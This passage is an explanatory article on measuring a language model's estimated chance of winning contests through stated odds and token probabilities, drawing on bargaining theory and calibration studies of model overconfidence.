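# Measuring a language model's win probability through stated odds, token probabilities and wagers

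## Win probability and the choice between fighting and conceding

A language model's win probability is the chance, between 0 and 1, that the model gives to its own victory in a contest, such as a debate before a judge, a hand of poker or a simulated war. This number matters most while the model can still concede, taking a smaller but certain outcome instead of spending resources to compete for the whole prize. Political scientists and economists have long studied this choice in states and people, and researchers now study it in language models. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) has models choose between "attack" and "do nothing" in each period, and a single attack ends the game. In one condition, 65 percent of the games ended in conflict.

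A large language model is a program that learns from a vast amount of text how to continue whatever text it receives. It has no part labelled "chance of winning", so researchers have to measure that number indirectly. They can ask the model for its odds (stated odds), read off the probability it gives to a next word such as "win" or "lose" (token probability), or offer it bets with known payoffs (a wager). They can also change the stakes, see where the model's choices flip, and work out what chance of winning would make those choices reasonable (choice-implied belief). "Belief" here means only a number that would account for what the model writes or does, whether or not models have beliefs in some richer sense.

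### The decision threshold

Take a contest with a prize worth $V$ to the winner and nothing to the loser. Fighting costs $c$, win or lose. Conceding brings a certain amount $s$. A contestant that gives itself a chance $p$ of winning expects this much from a fight:

$$p \cdot V + (1-p) \cdot 0 - c = pV - c.$$

Fighting is the better choice when $pV - c > s$, which rearranges to

$$p > \frac{s + c}{V}.$$

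The right-hand side is the decision threshold, the win probability at which fighting and conceding are worth the same.

Suppose the prize is 100, fighting costs 10, and the model can have 55 for conceding. The threshold is then (55 + 10)/100 = 0.65. Suppose also that the model's true chance of winning is 0.50, which it doesn't know. Fighting is therefore worth 40 on average, 15 less than the offer. A model that puts its chance at 0.60 expects 50 from fighting, so it concedes and loses nothing by its mistake. A model that puts its chance at 0.70 expects 60, so it fights and on average ends up 15 worse off than if it had conceded. How much an error in the win probability matters therefore depends on whether the threshold lies between the model's estimate and the true probability.

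The threshold win probability above which a model should fight depends on the stakes. Reducing the offer to 35 lowers the threshold to 0.45, so even a perfectly informed model should fight. If the offer rises above 90, the threshold exceeds 1 and no belief could justify fighting.

The derivation assumes that the contestant cares only about its average payoff, which economists call risk neutrality. Suppose instead that a contestant starts with 10 and values money by its square root, so that each extra unit counts for less than the one before. It ends with 100 if it fights and wins, 0 if it fights and loses, and 65 if it concedes. Its threshold for fighting is $\sqrt{65}/\sqrt{100}$, or about 0.81. If it believes its chance of winning is 0.70, it concedes, and an observer who assumed risk neutrality would wrongly conclude that it put its chance below 0.65. The observer could also be wrong about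 the cost $c$. If training has made a model reluctant to attack anyone, even in a game, it may act as though fighting cost far more than the 10 in the instructions.

Still, models do seem to follow roughly this kind of rule. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) reports an experiment in which models estimated their chance of success on contracts, then accepted or declined them. The researchers grouped the decisions by the model's wealth at the time of the offer and looked within each group for a cut-off in estimated chance of success, above which the model accepted and below which it declined. These cut-offs correctly predicted nearly all the decisions of every model tested. The contracts involved no opponent, so the result supports the form of the rule but doesn't show that models follow it in contests.

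### When two beliefs leave no room for a settlement

If the rival pays the 55 out of the prize, it keeps 45. With the same cost of 10 and the same even chance of winning, it could expect only 40 from fighting, so the deal is better for both sides.

Fearon (1995) showed how general this is in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, which treats war as a costly lottery. Suppose the prize is worth 1, side A wins with probability $p$, and fighting loses the two sides $c_A$ and $c_B$. War is then worth $p - c_A$ to A and $1 - p - c_B$ to B, so both sides do better with any division that gives A a share between $p - c_A$ and $p + c_B$. Such a range always exists because a settlement saves the $c_A + c_B$ that fighting would destroy. Fearon illustrates this with two people who are dividing 100 dollars and can instead fight for the whole sum, at even odds and a cost of 20 dollars each. Fighting is worth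 30 dollars to each, so every split from 31–69 to 69–31 leaves both better off. The argument assumes that the sides can divide the prize, that neither enjoys gambling for its own sake, and that they agree about $p$.

Suppose they don't agree. A thinks it wins with probability $p_A$, and B thinks that B wins with probability $p_B$. Each side's expected value from fighting is the least it will accept in a settlement, so A holds out for $p_A V - c_A$ and B for $p_B V - c_B$. No division of the prize can satisfy both when these minimums add up to more than $V$:

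$$(p_A V - c_A) + (p_B V - c_B) > V,$$

which is the same as

$$p_A + p_B > 1 + \frac{c_A + c_B}{V}.$$

In a contest without draws, the two sides' true chances of winning add up to 1. If their estimates add up to more than 1, the excess is shared over-optimism. They can still settle if the excess is smaller than the combined cost of fighting as a share of the stake. In the running example, fighting costs each side 10 out of a stake of 100, so that limit is 0.20. If both sides put their chances at 0.55, each wants at least 45, which leaves 10 to bargain over. If both say 0.65, each wants at least 55, which adds up to more than 100, so they fight.

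Fearon's historical case is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain of victory, while the Japanese chief of staff estimated a fifty-fifty chance if Japan attacked at once. The two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to nearly 1.5. By the formula, these estimates rule out a settlement only if the combined costs of war were less than about half of what was at stake.

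Fearon thought that sensible opponents could stay in such a position when each has private information about its own strength and a reason to bluff about it, since neither can then believe what the other announces. Fey and Ramsay (2007), in *Mutual Optimism and War*, objected that an opponent's readiness to fight is itself information. If both sides are willing to fight, each should conclude that it has overrated itself or underrated the other, and they should settle. Slantchev and Tarar (2011), in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, replied with a model in which one side must make an offer without knowing whether its rival is strong or weak. A generous offer guarantees peace, while a low offer concedes less if the rival is weak but brings war if it is strong. A side that is confident enough that its rival is weak therefore does better to make the low offer and risk war.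 They also point out that in Fey and Ramsay's setup one side can impose peace on an opponent who would rather fight, which seems to assume away most of the problem.

For language models, the central question in this dispute is whether a model lowers its estimate when it meets a confident opponent, which can be tested. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) gives some reason to doubt that models do this, because 61.7 percent of its 240 debates ended with both sides putting their own chance of winning above one half.

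### Where a model's probabilities come from

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the steps. For an answer of three tokens, $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$, that is

$$P(w_1 w_2 w_3) = P(w_1) \cdot P(w_2 \mid w_1) \cdot P(w_3 \mid w_1 w_2),$$

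with every factor also depending on the prompt. If the three steps have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of 0.18. If the prompt forces a one-word answer, "win" or "lose", there is just one factor, and one can compare the two words directly. A long sentence that means "win" gets a tiny probability for the dull reason that there are many other ways to phrase it. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, observe that token probability is the only confidence signal a model has by construction. A researcher must elicit or interpret all the others.

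Developers turn a raw text-predicting model into an assistant through post-training, often using reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the first model learns to write answers that the second one scores highly. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that raw models' next-token probabilities generally match how often the predicted outcomes occur, and that post-training significantly degrades this match. One suspected cause is that the scoring models often give confident answers higher scores, whether or not those answers are right.

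Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers train them to do this by rewarding answers that a program can check, as in mathematics. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that a model's confidence rises during such training and that its overconfidence gets worse. It isn't clear how much the visible reasoning contributes to the answer. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) forced a forecasting model to answer before reasoning, and found that its answer and confidence mostly matched those it gave after reasoning. Reasoning did improve accuracy, but only slightly. If contests work the same way, a model's win probability may be largely set before it writes anything about the opponent.

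### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

Calibration is agreement between forecast probabilities and how often the events happen. If a model gives itself a 0.70 chance of winning each of a hundred contests, it should win about seventy. Calibration is a property of many forecasts together, so one defeat doesn't refute a forecast of 0.70, and in the running example only a long series of contests would reveal miscalibration. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, which is calculated by grouping similar forecasts into bins and averaging the gaps between each bin's average forecast and its actual success rate, weighted by the number of forecasts in the bin.

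Discrimination is the ability to tell cases apart. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case (here, a contest the model wins) gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so adding the same amount to every forecast doesn't change it.

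The Brier score is the average squared distance between forecast and outcome,

$$BS = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2,$$

where $p_i$ is the forecast for contest $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Lower is better. It is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true belief. As *EpiCaR* (2026) notes, the score splits into calibration, resolution (how far the success rates differ between high and low forecasts) and the uncertainty of the events themselves, so it picks up both of the qualities above.

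A model that perfectly separates the contests it would win from those it would lose can still have a worse Brier score than one that gives every contest the same probability. Suppose two models each face ten contests on the terms of the running example, and each would win five if it fought all ten. The first assigns a win probability of 0.50 to every contest. Its calibration is perfect, its AUROC is 0.5 and its Brier score is 0.25. The second assigns 0.90 to each of the five it would win and 0.80 to each of the five it would lose. Its AUROC is a perfect 1, but its Brier score is 0.325 because it is badly overconfident about the losses.

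If each model fights only when its forecast is above the 0.65 threshold, the first concedes all ten contests and collects 55 each time, while the second fights all ten and averages 40. Yet the second model's forecasts are more valuable, because someone who knew they were inflated could raise the threshold to 0.85, fight only the five winnable contests, and average 72.5.

Researchers disagree about whether to report calibration or ordering. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses AUROC because models often state their confidence on the wrong scale, which doesn't affect a measure of ordering. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful for deployment because it doesn't measure whether the stated probabilities are accurate. Their view seems right for a model that decides by itself whether to fight, since the stakes fix the win probability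 at which fighting is worthwhile, and a shifted scale leads to bad decisions. Ordering matters more to an outside analyst who can rescale the numbers first.

### Predicting the winner and predicting the model

The previous section scores a win probability against the outcome of the contest. One can also score it against whether the model then fights or concedes, and a measure can pass one test and fail the other. Suppose that in the running example the model states odds of 0.70 and then fights, while its token probabilities put its chance of winning at 0.50. The token probabilities give the correct chance, but the threshold rule applied to them wrongly predicts a concession. Applied to the stated odds, which are too high, the rule correctly predicts that the model fights.

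When language models answer questions, their stated confidence can predict whether they will commit to an answer better than it predicts whether the answer is correct. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer questions and rate their confidence, with no information about the choice that would follow. Each model later saw its answer again and either committed to it, in which case a fictitious user would receive it, or abstained with "I don't know". Kumaran computed two AUROCs for each confidence signal, one for correctness and one for commitment. Across eight models and four sets of questions, the AUROC of stated confidence was 0.16 higher on average for commitment than for correctness. Token probabilities, which Kumaran had rescaled to improve their calibration, showed no reliable gap.

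Part of such a gap could be mechanical. If a model commits whenever its confidence passes a cut-off, its confidence will predict commitment almost perfectly, even if it predicts correctness poorly. Kumaran checked for this in the models that answer without reasoning first, by removing from stated confidence whatever it shared with the token probabilities. In the typical case, the remainder still predicted commitment, with an AUROC of 0.64, but was no better than chance at predicting correctness, at 0.49. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Stated confidence predicted accuracy less well than token probabilities did, but in all four models it added to what the token probabilities could predict about abstention.

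Abstaining from a question resembles conceding a contest, but there is no rival, and the answer is already right or wrong when the model rates it. A contest at even odds stays uncertain however much the model knows. No known study takes all four measures on the same contests, and most of the evidence comes from related work on contracts, abstention, prediction markets and poker. Which test matters depends on what the result is for. A client deciding whether to go to court needs a number that predicts the verdict, while someone worried that an automated negotiator will refuse a fair settlement needs the number the negotiator will act on, even if it is wrong.

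## Asking the model to state its odds

The easiest way to measure a model's win probability is to ask for it. In the running example, a researcher describes the contest and asks the model for its chance of winning as a percentage. The model answers 73. Based on that estimate of 0.73, fighting is worth 63, which is more than the offer of 55, so the stated odds predict that the model will fight.

The method works with any model that can write a number and needs no access to the model's internals. Its weakness is that it gives the model no incentive to be accurate, so the researcher has to assume that the model would act on the number it writes. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) found in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* that models often act against their stated confidence. The wording of the question also changes the answer, sometimes by more than the 8 points between 73 and the threshold.

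### Describing the contest

"Will you win?" is a vague question if the contest can end in a draw. Suppose a draw splits the prize of 100 equally, and the model gives itself a 0.62 chance of winning outright and a 0.10 chance of a draw. Fighting is then worth 62 + 5 − 10 = 57, which is better than conceding. But if the model reports only the 0.62, the researcher compares it with the 0.65 threshold and predicts a concession. To avoid this, the researcher can ask for the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss, which must add up to 100 percent, or state a tie-break that rules draws out. For a debate, the prompt also needs to say who decides, because a model that correctly expects to make the better arguments may still be wrong that a particular judge will prefer them.

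The prompt should also name the opponent and give its version, tools and time limit. Otherwise the model has to imagine an opponent, and a high answer could mean that it rates itself highly or that it expects a weak one. Models can also lose track of which side they are on. In *Confident at the moment of action* (Joshi, 2026), models played a chess variant in which each player can secretly transfer the king's role to another piece, and the opponent wins by capturing that piece. On every turn, the model chose a move and estimated which of the opponent's pieces held the role. The prompt had to state which colour the model was playing and that it must guess only the opponent's pieces. These instructions made a substantial difference for some models.

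The researcher should leave the offer of 55 out of the prompt, though. If the prompt includes the offer, the model may first decide whether to take it and then give a number that justifies the decision.

### Before, during or after play

An estimate made before the contest matters most for the choice between fighting and conceding, because the model has not yet spent anything. If the model can still concede midway, a later estimate needs a new threshold, because the model cannot recover what it has already spent. Suppose it has spent 6 of the 10 and the offer of 55 still stands. Continuing costs only 4 more, so the threshold falls from 0.65 to 0.59.

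The best evidence on when to ask for the odds comes from programming tasks, which have no opponent. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 100 difficult tasks to agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps with tools. Agents running on GPT-5.2 Codex solved 35 percent of the tasks, those on Gemini 3 Pro 22 percent, and those on Claude Opus 4.5 27 percent. Other agents running on the same models estimated the chance of success after seeing only the task and existing code, the work in progress, or the finished solution. Those that saw the finished solution gave average estimates of 73, 77 and 61 percent, in the same order. Asking earlier did not fix the overconfidence, and Gemini's average estimate before the work began was 99 percent.

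Estimates made before the work separated successes from failures slightly better than those made after it. AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.58 for GPT, from 0.64 to 0.55 for Claude, and from 0.53 to 0.51 for Gemini. With only 100 tasks, these gaps could be due to chance, though all three go in the same direction. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution distracts the agent from how hard the task was.

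Confidence usually fell as the work went on. Claude's average dropped from 58 percent a quarter of the way through to 17 percent at the three-quarter mark, which was below its true success rate. The drop was slightly larger in attempts that succeeded than in those that failed, so a model that conceded because of this kind of doubt would give up winning positions as readily as losing ones.

Asking during play has the advantage that the model answers about the situation it is in. Joshi found that tests on isolated positions overstated performance in real games by 28 points for one model set-up and 41 for another. The estimates from real games were still poor. In 62 captures, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was at least 50 percent sure that it was taking the piece that mattered, but it was right only once. This is partly a selection effect, because a piece that is easy to capture is less likely to be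 the one the opponent is hiding. The model was also the worst calibrated of fifteen in an earlier benchmark, so it is not typical.

Asking a question in the middle of a game can also affect how the model plays afterward. Joshi describes MafiaScope, a tool for the party game Mafia that avoids this by asking its questions in a copy of the player's conversation and keeping the answers out of the game.

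Asking the model for its odds after it finishes a task, but before being told the result, tests whether it can judge its own performance. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a two-year comparison of people and chatbots. People were still a little overconfident after doing a task, but less so than before, while the chatbots tended to become more overconfident, even when they had done badly.

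### Percentages, odds and words

Odds of $a$ to $b$ in favour of winning correspond to a probability of

$$p = \frac{a}{a+b},$$

so 3 to 1 means 0.75. In the other direction, the odds in favour are $p/(1-p)$. The model's 0.73 becomes 73 to 27, or about 2.7 to 1, and the threshold of 0.65 becomes 13 to 7. Bookmakers traditionally quote odds against an outcome, and to them 3 to 1 means 0.25. A prompt that doesn't specify the direction can therefore turn a favourite into an outsider. Percentages have the same problem to a lesser degree. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, noticed in preliminary tests that models sometimes inverted a scale from 0 to 100 and used higher numbers for less likely events, so their prompt spelled out what 0, 50 and 100 meant.

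A researcher can instead ask the model to choose from labelled classes, such as "unlikely", "even chance" and "likely". Petridis and colleagues asked 19 models to put numbers on eleven such expressions and compared the answers with averages from 20 studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do and mostly gave similar numbers. The largest gap was for "possible", which the models put at about 51 percent on average and people at about 37 percent. Most models also gave higher numbers than people do for "unlikely" and "improbable". Asking for an explanation made each model's answers more consistent but increased the differences between models, which is a drawback if two different models are competing against each other.

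The probabilities for opposite words also don't add up to 100 percent. "Likely" and "unlikely" together come to about 96 percent for the models and 85 percent for people. If one contestant calls its own victory likely and its rival calls its own victory unlikely, they agree, but a researcher who converts both words with the human averages will get probabilities that add up to 15 percentage points too few. Classes are good enough for sorting contests roughly, but a number is better when a decision depends on whether the model's probability is above or below 0.65.

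### Favourite numbers and near-maximum answers

A model's stated confidence is less precise than it looks, because models use only a few of the available numbers. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) had six models answer factual and mathematical questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Each model's three most common values made up between 78 and 92 percent of its ratings, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 available values. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated its confidence at 100 in 68 percent of cases and was right in 79 percent of those. GPT-5.2's most common rating was 95, and 85 percent of the answers it gave that rating were right.

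Small models can be much worse at stating their odds. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) found that Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, gave near-maximum confidence 97.7 percent of the time, though only 57 percent of its answers were right. The AUROC of its confidence was 0.554, barely better than guessing. A researcher who got such answers about contests would predict that the model would fight at almost any stakes, and would learn almost nothing about which contests it could win.

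A coarser scale helps a little. Dai and Wang tried five scales and found that ratings from 0 to 20 carried the most information about whether an answer was right. Their measure equals 1 when the ratings capture all the information that the model's performance allows. Moving from the 0–100 scale to the 0–20 scale raised it from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.74 to 0.79 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A scale from 0 to 5 was too coarse and did worst. When the bottom of the scale was raised to 60, the models' ratings still clustered near the top. On the 0–20 scale, the model in the running example would have to answer 14 or 15, which means 0.70 or 0.75. Both are above 0.65, so the prediction stays the same.

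### Repeating the question

A single answer may be a fluke, so it is better to ask several times and average the answers. Each repetition needs a new conversation, so that the model cannot see its earlier answers. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) reports that models tend to stick to an earlier answer when it is visible, so ten answers from one conversation might be little more informative than one. Varying the wording and swapping the order of the two contestants in the prompt also help.

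The researcher should convert odds to probabilities before averaging. Suppose a model gives odds of 1 to 2 in one conversation and 4 to 1 in another. The probabilities are 0.33 and 0.80, and their average of 0.57 predicts a concession. Averaging the odds themselves gives 2.25 to 1, or a probability of 0.69, which predicts a fight.

Very different sets of answers can also have the same average. Ten answers that average 73 might all lie between 70 and 76, or five might be 50 and five 96. In the second case the model has no settled estimate, and its decision may depend on which number it happens to produce. Averaging reduces random variation, but not a bias that every answer shares. If the model overstates its chances by 20 points each time, the average will also be 20 points too high.

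Repetition works far better for questions with known answers. Cacioli had Gemma answer each question ten times, and the number of correct answers predicted almost perfectly whether the model would be right on another attempt (AUROC 0.999). This method doesn't work for a contest that hasn't been played yet, because counting correct answers requires an answer key.

### Two checks that need no record of who won

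A researcher can catch some errors before anyone knows the result. One check uses the fact that the two sides' true chances add up to 1 in a contest without draws. If A's true chance is $q$, then B's is $1-q$, and the sum of the two sides' errors is

$$(p_A - q) + \bigl(p_B - (1-q)\bigr) = p_A + p_B - 1.$$

The unknown $q$ cancels out, so the two sides' average overestimate is half the amount by which the sum of their stated probabilities exceeds 1, whichever side is the favourite. If the stated win probability is 73 percent for both the model in the running example and its rival, the sum is 1.46 and the average overestimate is 23 points. The sum is also above the limit of 1.20 from the previous section, so no division of the prize would satisfy both sides.

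This check applies most strictly to averages over many contests. In a single hand of poker, two players may each hold strong cards that the other can't see, so both may reasonably think they are ahead. Over all the hands they play, two well-calibrated players' estimates will still sum to 1 on average. The researcher must include the hands in which somebody folded, because contests that both sides chose to fight tend to be those in which both were optimistic. A sum above 1 in those contests is partly a result of this selection.

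The other check is to have a model compete against a copy of itself. The copies are equally able, so before they start, each should put its chance of winning at 50 percent, provided the conditions are equal. If one side of a debate is easier to argue, or the first player has an advantage, the researcher should have the copies swap places and average the results. Once play has begun, one copy may be doing better and its estimate can rise above 50 percent, but the other's should fall by the same amount.

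Failing either check reveals a problem with the estimates, but estimates can pass both and still be wrong. A model that always gives odds of 1 to 1 would pass both checks without using any information about the contests. Estimates of 90 and 10 percent from two rivals would pass the sum check even if their true chances were equal.

### Both sides expect to win

*When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* applied both checks to ten language models. The models debated public policy over three rounds, and after each round both debaters rated their chance of winning from 0 to 100. Each of four settings had 60 debates. Different models faced each other in one setting, and each model faced a copy of itself in the other three.

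When different models debated each other, they put their chances of winning at an average of 72.9 percent after the opening speeches and 83.3 percent by the end. The correct average is 50 percent, since every debate has one winner and one loser. The models therefore overestimated their chances by about 23 points at first and 33 points at the end, after hearing all of the other side's arguments. In 37 of the 60 debates (61.7 percent), both sides put their chances at 75 percent or higher at the same time, so their estimates added up to at least 150 percent instead of 100.

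Estimates like these score badly whoever wins. If both sides put their chance of winning at 83.3 percent, their average Brier score is 0.36, worse than the 0.25 they would get by always saying 50 percent.

The debates between copies suggest that some of the inflation doesn't come from misjudging a difference in ability, since there was none. The average estimate was 64.1 percent at the start and 75.2 percent at the end. The opening figure is about 9 points lower than in debates between different models, so the models may have made some allowance for an equal opponent, but it was still 14 points too high. When the researchers told the models that their chance was exactly 50 percent, the opening average was 50.0. The models could simply have been repeating the number in the prompt, and the average still rose to 57.1 by the end. It should not have moved, because any increase in one copy's chance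 of winning is an equal decrease in the other's.

The main results don't fit the explanation that the models were bluffing to impress their opponents, as Fearon's states do when they exaggerate their strength, because the opponents never saw those estimates. Confidence also rose in the remaining setting, where each copy could see the other's estimates. The opponent's confidence was evidence that the debate was going less well than it seemed, yet the models did not lower their estimates to an even chance. The study also found that the estimates sometimes disagreed with the models' private written reasoning, so a researcher with access to the reasoning should read it alongside the number.

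The study calls the ratings bets, but they had no payoffs. A model that bet 90 stood to win or lose no more than one that bet 50. The ratings are therefore stated odds, and they don't show what the same models would have done with something at stake.

Judging a policy debate is unreliable, so the study's verdicts can't show which models had good reason to be confident. The two checks don't use the verdicts, so they avoid this problem but reveal only the overall inflation in confidence, not which debater was mistaken. The study also tested only models from 2025 or earlier, which stronger ones have since replaced. No published study is known to have repeated the experiment with models from late 2026.

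In the closest later work, *CRAwDAD* (2025), pairs of models debated questions about cause and effect. Models that defended their answers did not become less confident after criticism, which matches the earlier result, but a model was more likely to change its answer when its opponent was more confident. This may differ from the earlier result because these models were free to switch sides, while a debater with an assigned side has to keep arguing for it. The confidence levels in *CRAwDAD* mean little on their own, because the prompt told the models to be confident.

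The programming agents studied by Kaddour and colleagues are newer than the debaters, and they were overconfident by a similar or larger margin. Unlike the debaters' estimates, theirs mostly fell as the work went on. The agents that gave those falling estimates were reviewing someone else's attempt and had been told to look for signs of confusion, whereas the debaters had just written a speech in their own favour. These different tasks may explain the contrast better than any improvement in the models.

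### Asking the model how it might lose

If arguing for one side inflates a model's confidence, briefly arguing the other side should lower it. In the debate study, prompting a model to consider how it might lose reduced the rise in its confidence, but its estimates stayed above 50 percent. Kaddour and colleagues tested a similar idea by telling reviewers to look for bugs before estimating the chance that a finished solution was correct. The reviewers gave 72 percent of the failed solutions at least a 0.7 chance of being correct with the ordinary prompt, compared with 45 percent with the bug-finding prompt.

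The bug-finding prompt may not have made the reviewers better at telling good solutions from bad ones. GPT lowered its estimates by 11 points for solutions that worked and 12 points for solutions that failed, so the prompt only made its estimates more pessimistic overall. Rescaling GPT's original estimates against the known results reduced the calibration error much further than the prompt did, to 0.01 rather than 0.30. Gemini and Claude lowered their estimates more for the failures, which suggests that their judgement did improve, but the sample was too small to be sure.

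For a contest, whether to correct the model's stated odds depends on whether the researcher wants to predict the outcome or the model's decision to fight. If the model in the running example inflates its chances by 23 points, as the debaters did on average at the start, the corrected figure is 50 percent, which happens to be its true chance. But the model has not made that correction, so the uncorrected 73 percent is still the better guide to whether it will fight. A prompt about how the model might lose is different because the model reads it. If the prompt lowers the estimate to 60 percent, it may also change the decision, and the researcher can no longer treat the answer as a measurement of what the model would have done without the prompt.

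## Reading the odds from token probabilities

The model in the running example wrote that its chance of winning was 73 percent. A researcher who can see its token probabilities doesn't have to rely on the number it writes. Instead, the researcher usually makes the model choose between two words and compares the probability of each.

### Forcing a one-word answer

The researcher describes the contest, rules out draws, and tells the model to answer only "win" or "lose". The answer has to come first, because any words before it would change the probabilities. For multiple-choice questions, Kumaran told models to put a single digit on the first line, with no other characters. Digits also suit contests (1 for a win, 2 for a loss), since a model's vocabulary may split "win" or "lose" into pieces.

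The software then returns log-probabilities, which are the natural logarithms of the probabilities. They are never above zero, and a value closer to zero means a more probable token. If $\ell_W$ and $\ell_L$ are the log-probabilities of "win" and "lose", the win probability is

$$p = \frac{e^{\ell_W}}{e^{\ell_W} + e^{\ell_L}}.$$

Suppose the model in the running example gives log probabilities of −0.60 for "win" and −1.00 for "lose". These are probabilities of 0.549 and 0.368, which add up to 0.917. The remaining 0.083 belongs to other tokens. Dividing 0.549 by 0.917 gives a win probability of about 0.60. At that probability fighting is worth 50, so the token probabilities predict that the model will take the offer of 55, whereas its stated odds predicted that it would fight.

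Some of the missing 0.083 may belong to other spellings, such as "Win" with a capital or "win" with a space in front, which are separate tokens. *Confidence Under the Hood* (Kumar, Morabito and colleagues, 2024) used only the most probable spelling of each option, which made little difference because such ambiguities arose in fewer than 3 percent of cases. Adding the probabilities of the spellings is safer, since they all give the same answer. If "win" has a probability of 0.35, "Win" 0.33 and "lose" 0.30, adding gives a win probability of 0.69, which predicts a fight, while using only the most probable spelling gives 0.54, which predicts a concession.

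The researcher should also check the sum of the two probabilities before dividing by it. Probabilities of 0.03 for "win" and 0.02 for "lose" give 0.60 as well, but 95 percent of the probability went to other tokens, perhaps ones that begin a refusal or "It depends". Such a result provides very little evidence about the contest, and the prompt needs rewriting. Many services return only the few most probable tokens, so "lose" may be missing from the list. The researcher then knows only that its probability is lower than that of the last token listed.

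### What the probability of a word measures

The 0.60 is the probability that the model answers "win". Reading it as the chance of victory requires assuming that the model divides its probability between the two answers in proportion to how likely each outcome is.

Treating the probability of the word "win" as the model's estimate of its chance of winning is reasonable for a raw model, which learns only to predict text. If 60 percent of the accounts of such contests end in a win, the best prediction gives "win" a probability of 0.60. The assumption is less reasonable for a model trained to give correct answers. If the chance of winning is 0.60, "win" is always the better answer, so training that rewards correct answers pushes its probability towards 1. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* found that post-training damages calibration, which this may partly explain.

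Token probabilities keep some information after post-training. Kumaran's four models that answer without reasoning had all been post-trained, and their token probabilities still separated right answers from wrong ones, with AUROCs between 0.62 and 0.80. For a contest, though, post-training could remove information needed to apply the threshold of 0.65. If a model answers "win" with near certainty whenever its chance is above one half, its token probability is almost the same at a chance of 0.55 as at 0.90, so it hardly helps to tell which side of the threshold the chance is on.

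The likelihood of the model's own text is also often called confidence. It is either the probability of the whole answer or an average per token, which avoids penalising long answers. Suppose the model writes a twelve-token sentence predicting that it will lose because its opponent has more time, and each token has a probability of 0.95. The whole sentence has a likelihood of 0.54, and the average per token is 0.95. Neither number is a win probability. Someone who put 0.95 into the threshold rule would predict that the model will fight, even though it had just written that it would lose.

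Text likelihood measures how predictable the wording was. It can still be useful for questions with free-form answers, which have no fixed set of options to compare. Kumaran used a score of this kind for one set of free-form questions, but noted that it isn't directly equivalent to a probability over options.

Even with a fixed set of options, "confidence" can mean the probability of the answer the model chose, as Kumar and colleagues define it. If the model answers "lose" with probability 0.70, its confidence is 0.70 and its win probability is 0.30.

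### True or false, and numbers

A researcher can show the model the statement "I will win" and compare the probabilities it assigns to "true" and "false", instead of asking it who will win. The idea goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022), which had models propose answers to questions and then measured the probability they assigned to a proposed answer being true.

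The researcher can check this version by also testing the opposite statement. Suppose the model gives "true" a probability of 0.70 for "I will win" and 0.50 for "I will lose". In a contest without draws, the two should add up to 1, but they add up to 1.20, so the model seems to lean towards "true" whatever the statement. If the lean is the same size for both statements, averaging 0.70 with 1 − 0.50 removes it and gives 0.60.

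Another option is to ask for a percentage, as one would for stated odds, and use the probabilities of all the numbers the model might have written. Their average is

$$E = \frac{\sum_v v \cdot P(v)}{\sum_v P(v)},$$

where $v$ runs over the possible numbers and $P(v)$ is the probability of each. Suppose the model gives 50 a probability of 0.30, 60 a probability of 0.20, 70 a probability of 0.40 and 80 a probability of 0.10. The average is 63, which predicts a concession, although the single most probable answer is 70, which predicts a fight.

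The calculation is harder when the model's vocabulary splits numbers into digits. The probability of "73" is then the probability of "7" times the probability of "3" after "7", so the researcher needs another query for each possible first digit. A scale from 0 to 9 avoids this but is less precise.

Asking for stated odds very many times, each in a fresh context, would give this average, so reading it from token probabilities is a more precise version of the previous section's method and has the same biases.

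### Option order and wording

A model may give an option a higher probability for reasons unrelated to the contest, such as its coming first in the prompt or being a more common word. Asking twice, with the options swapped, and averaging the gap between their log-probabilities corrects for order.

Suppose the gap $\ell_W - \ell_L$ is 0.70 when the prompt offers "win or lose" and 0.10 when it offers "lose or win". The first gives a win probability of 0.67 and the second 0.52, so the order alone determines whether the researcher predicts a fight. If being first adds the same amount to either word, averaging the two gaps cancels the effect, and the average of 0.40 gives the win probability of 0.60 in the running example. Order shifts the gap by 0.30 in each direction, which is large compared with the average gap, and a researcher who tried only one order could not detect the shift.

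Swapping the order of the answer options doesn't remove a preference for the word "win". Using digits as labels helps, if "1" means a win in half the prompts and a loss in the other half. Rephrasing the question also helps, for instance by asking whether the opponent will win.

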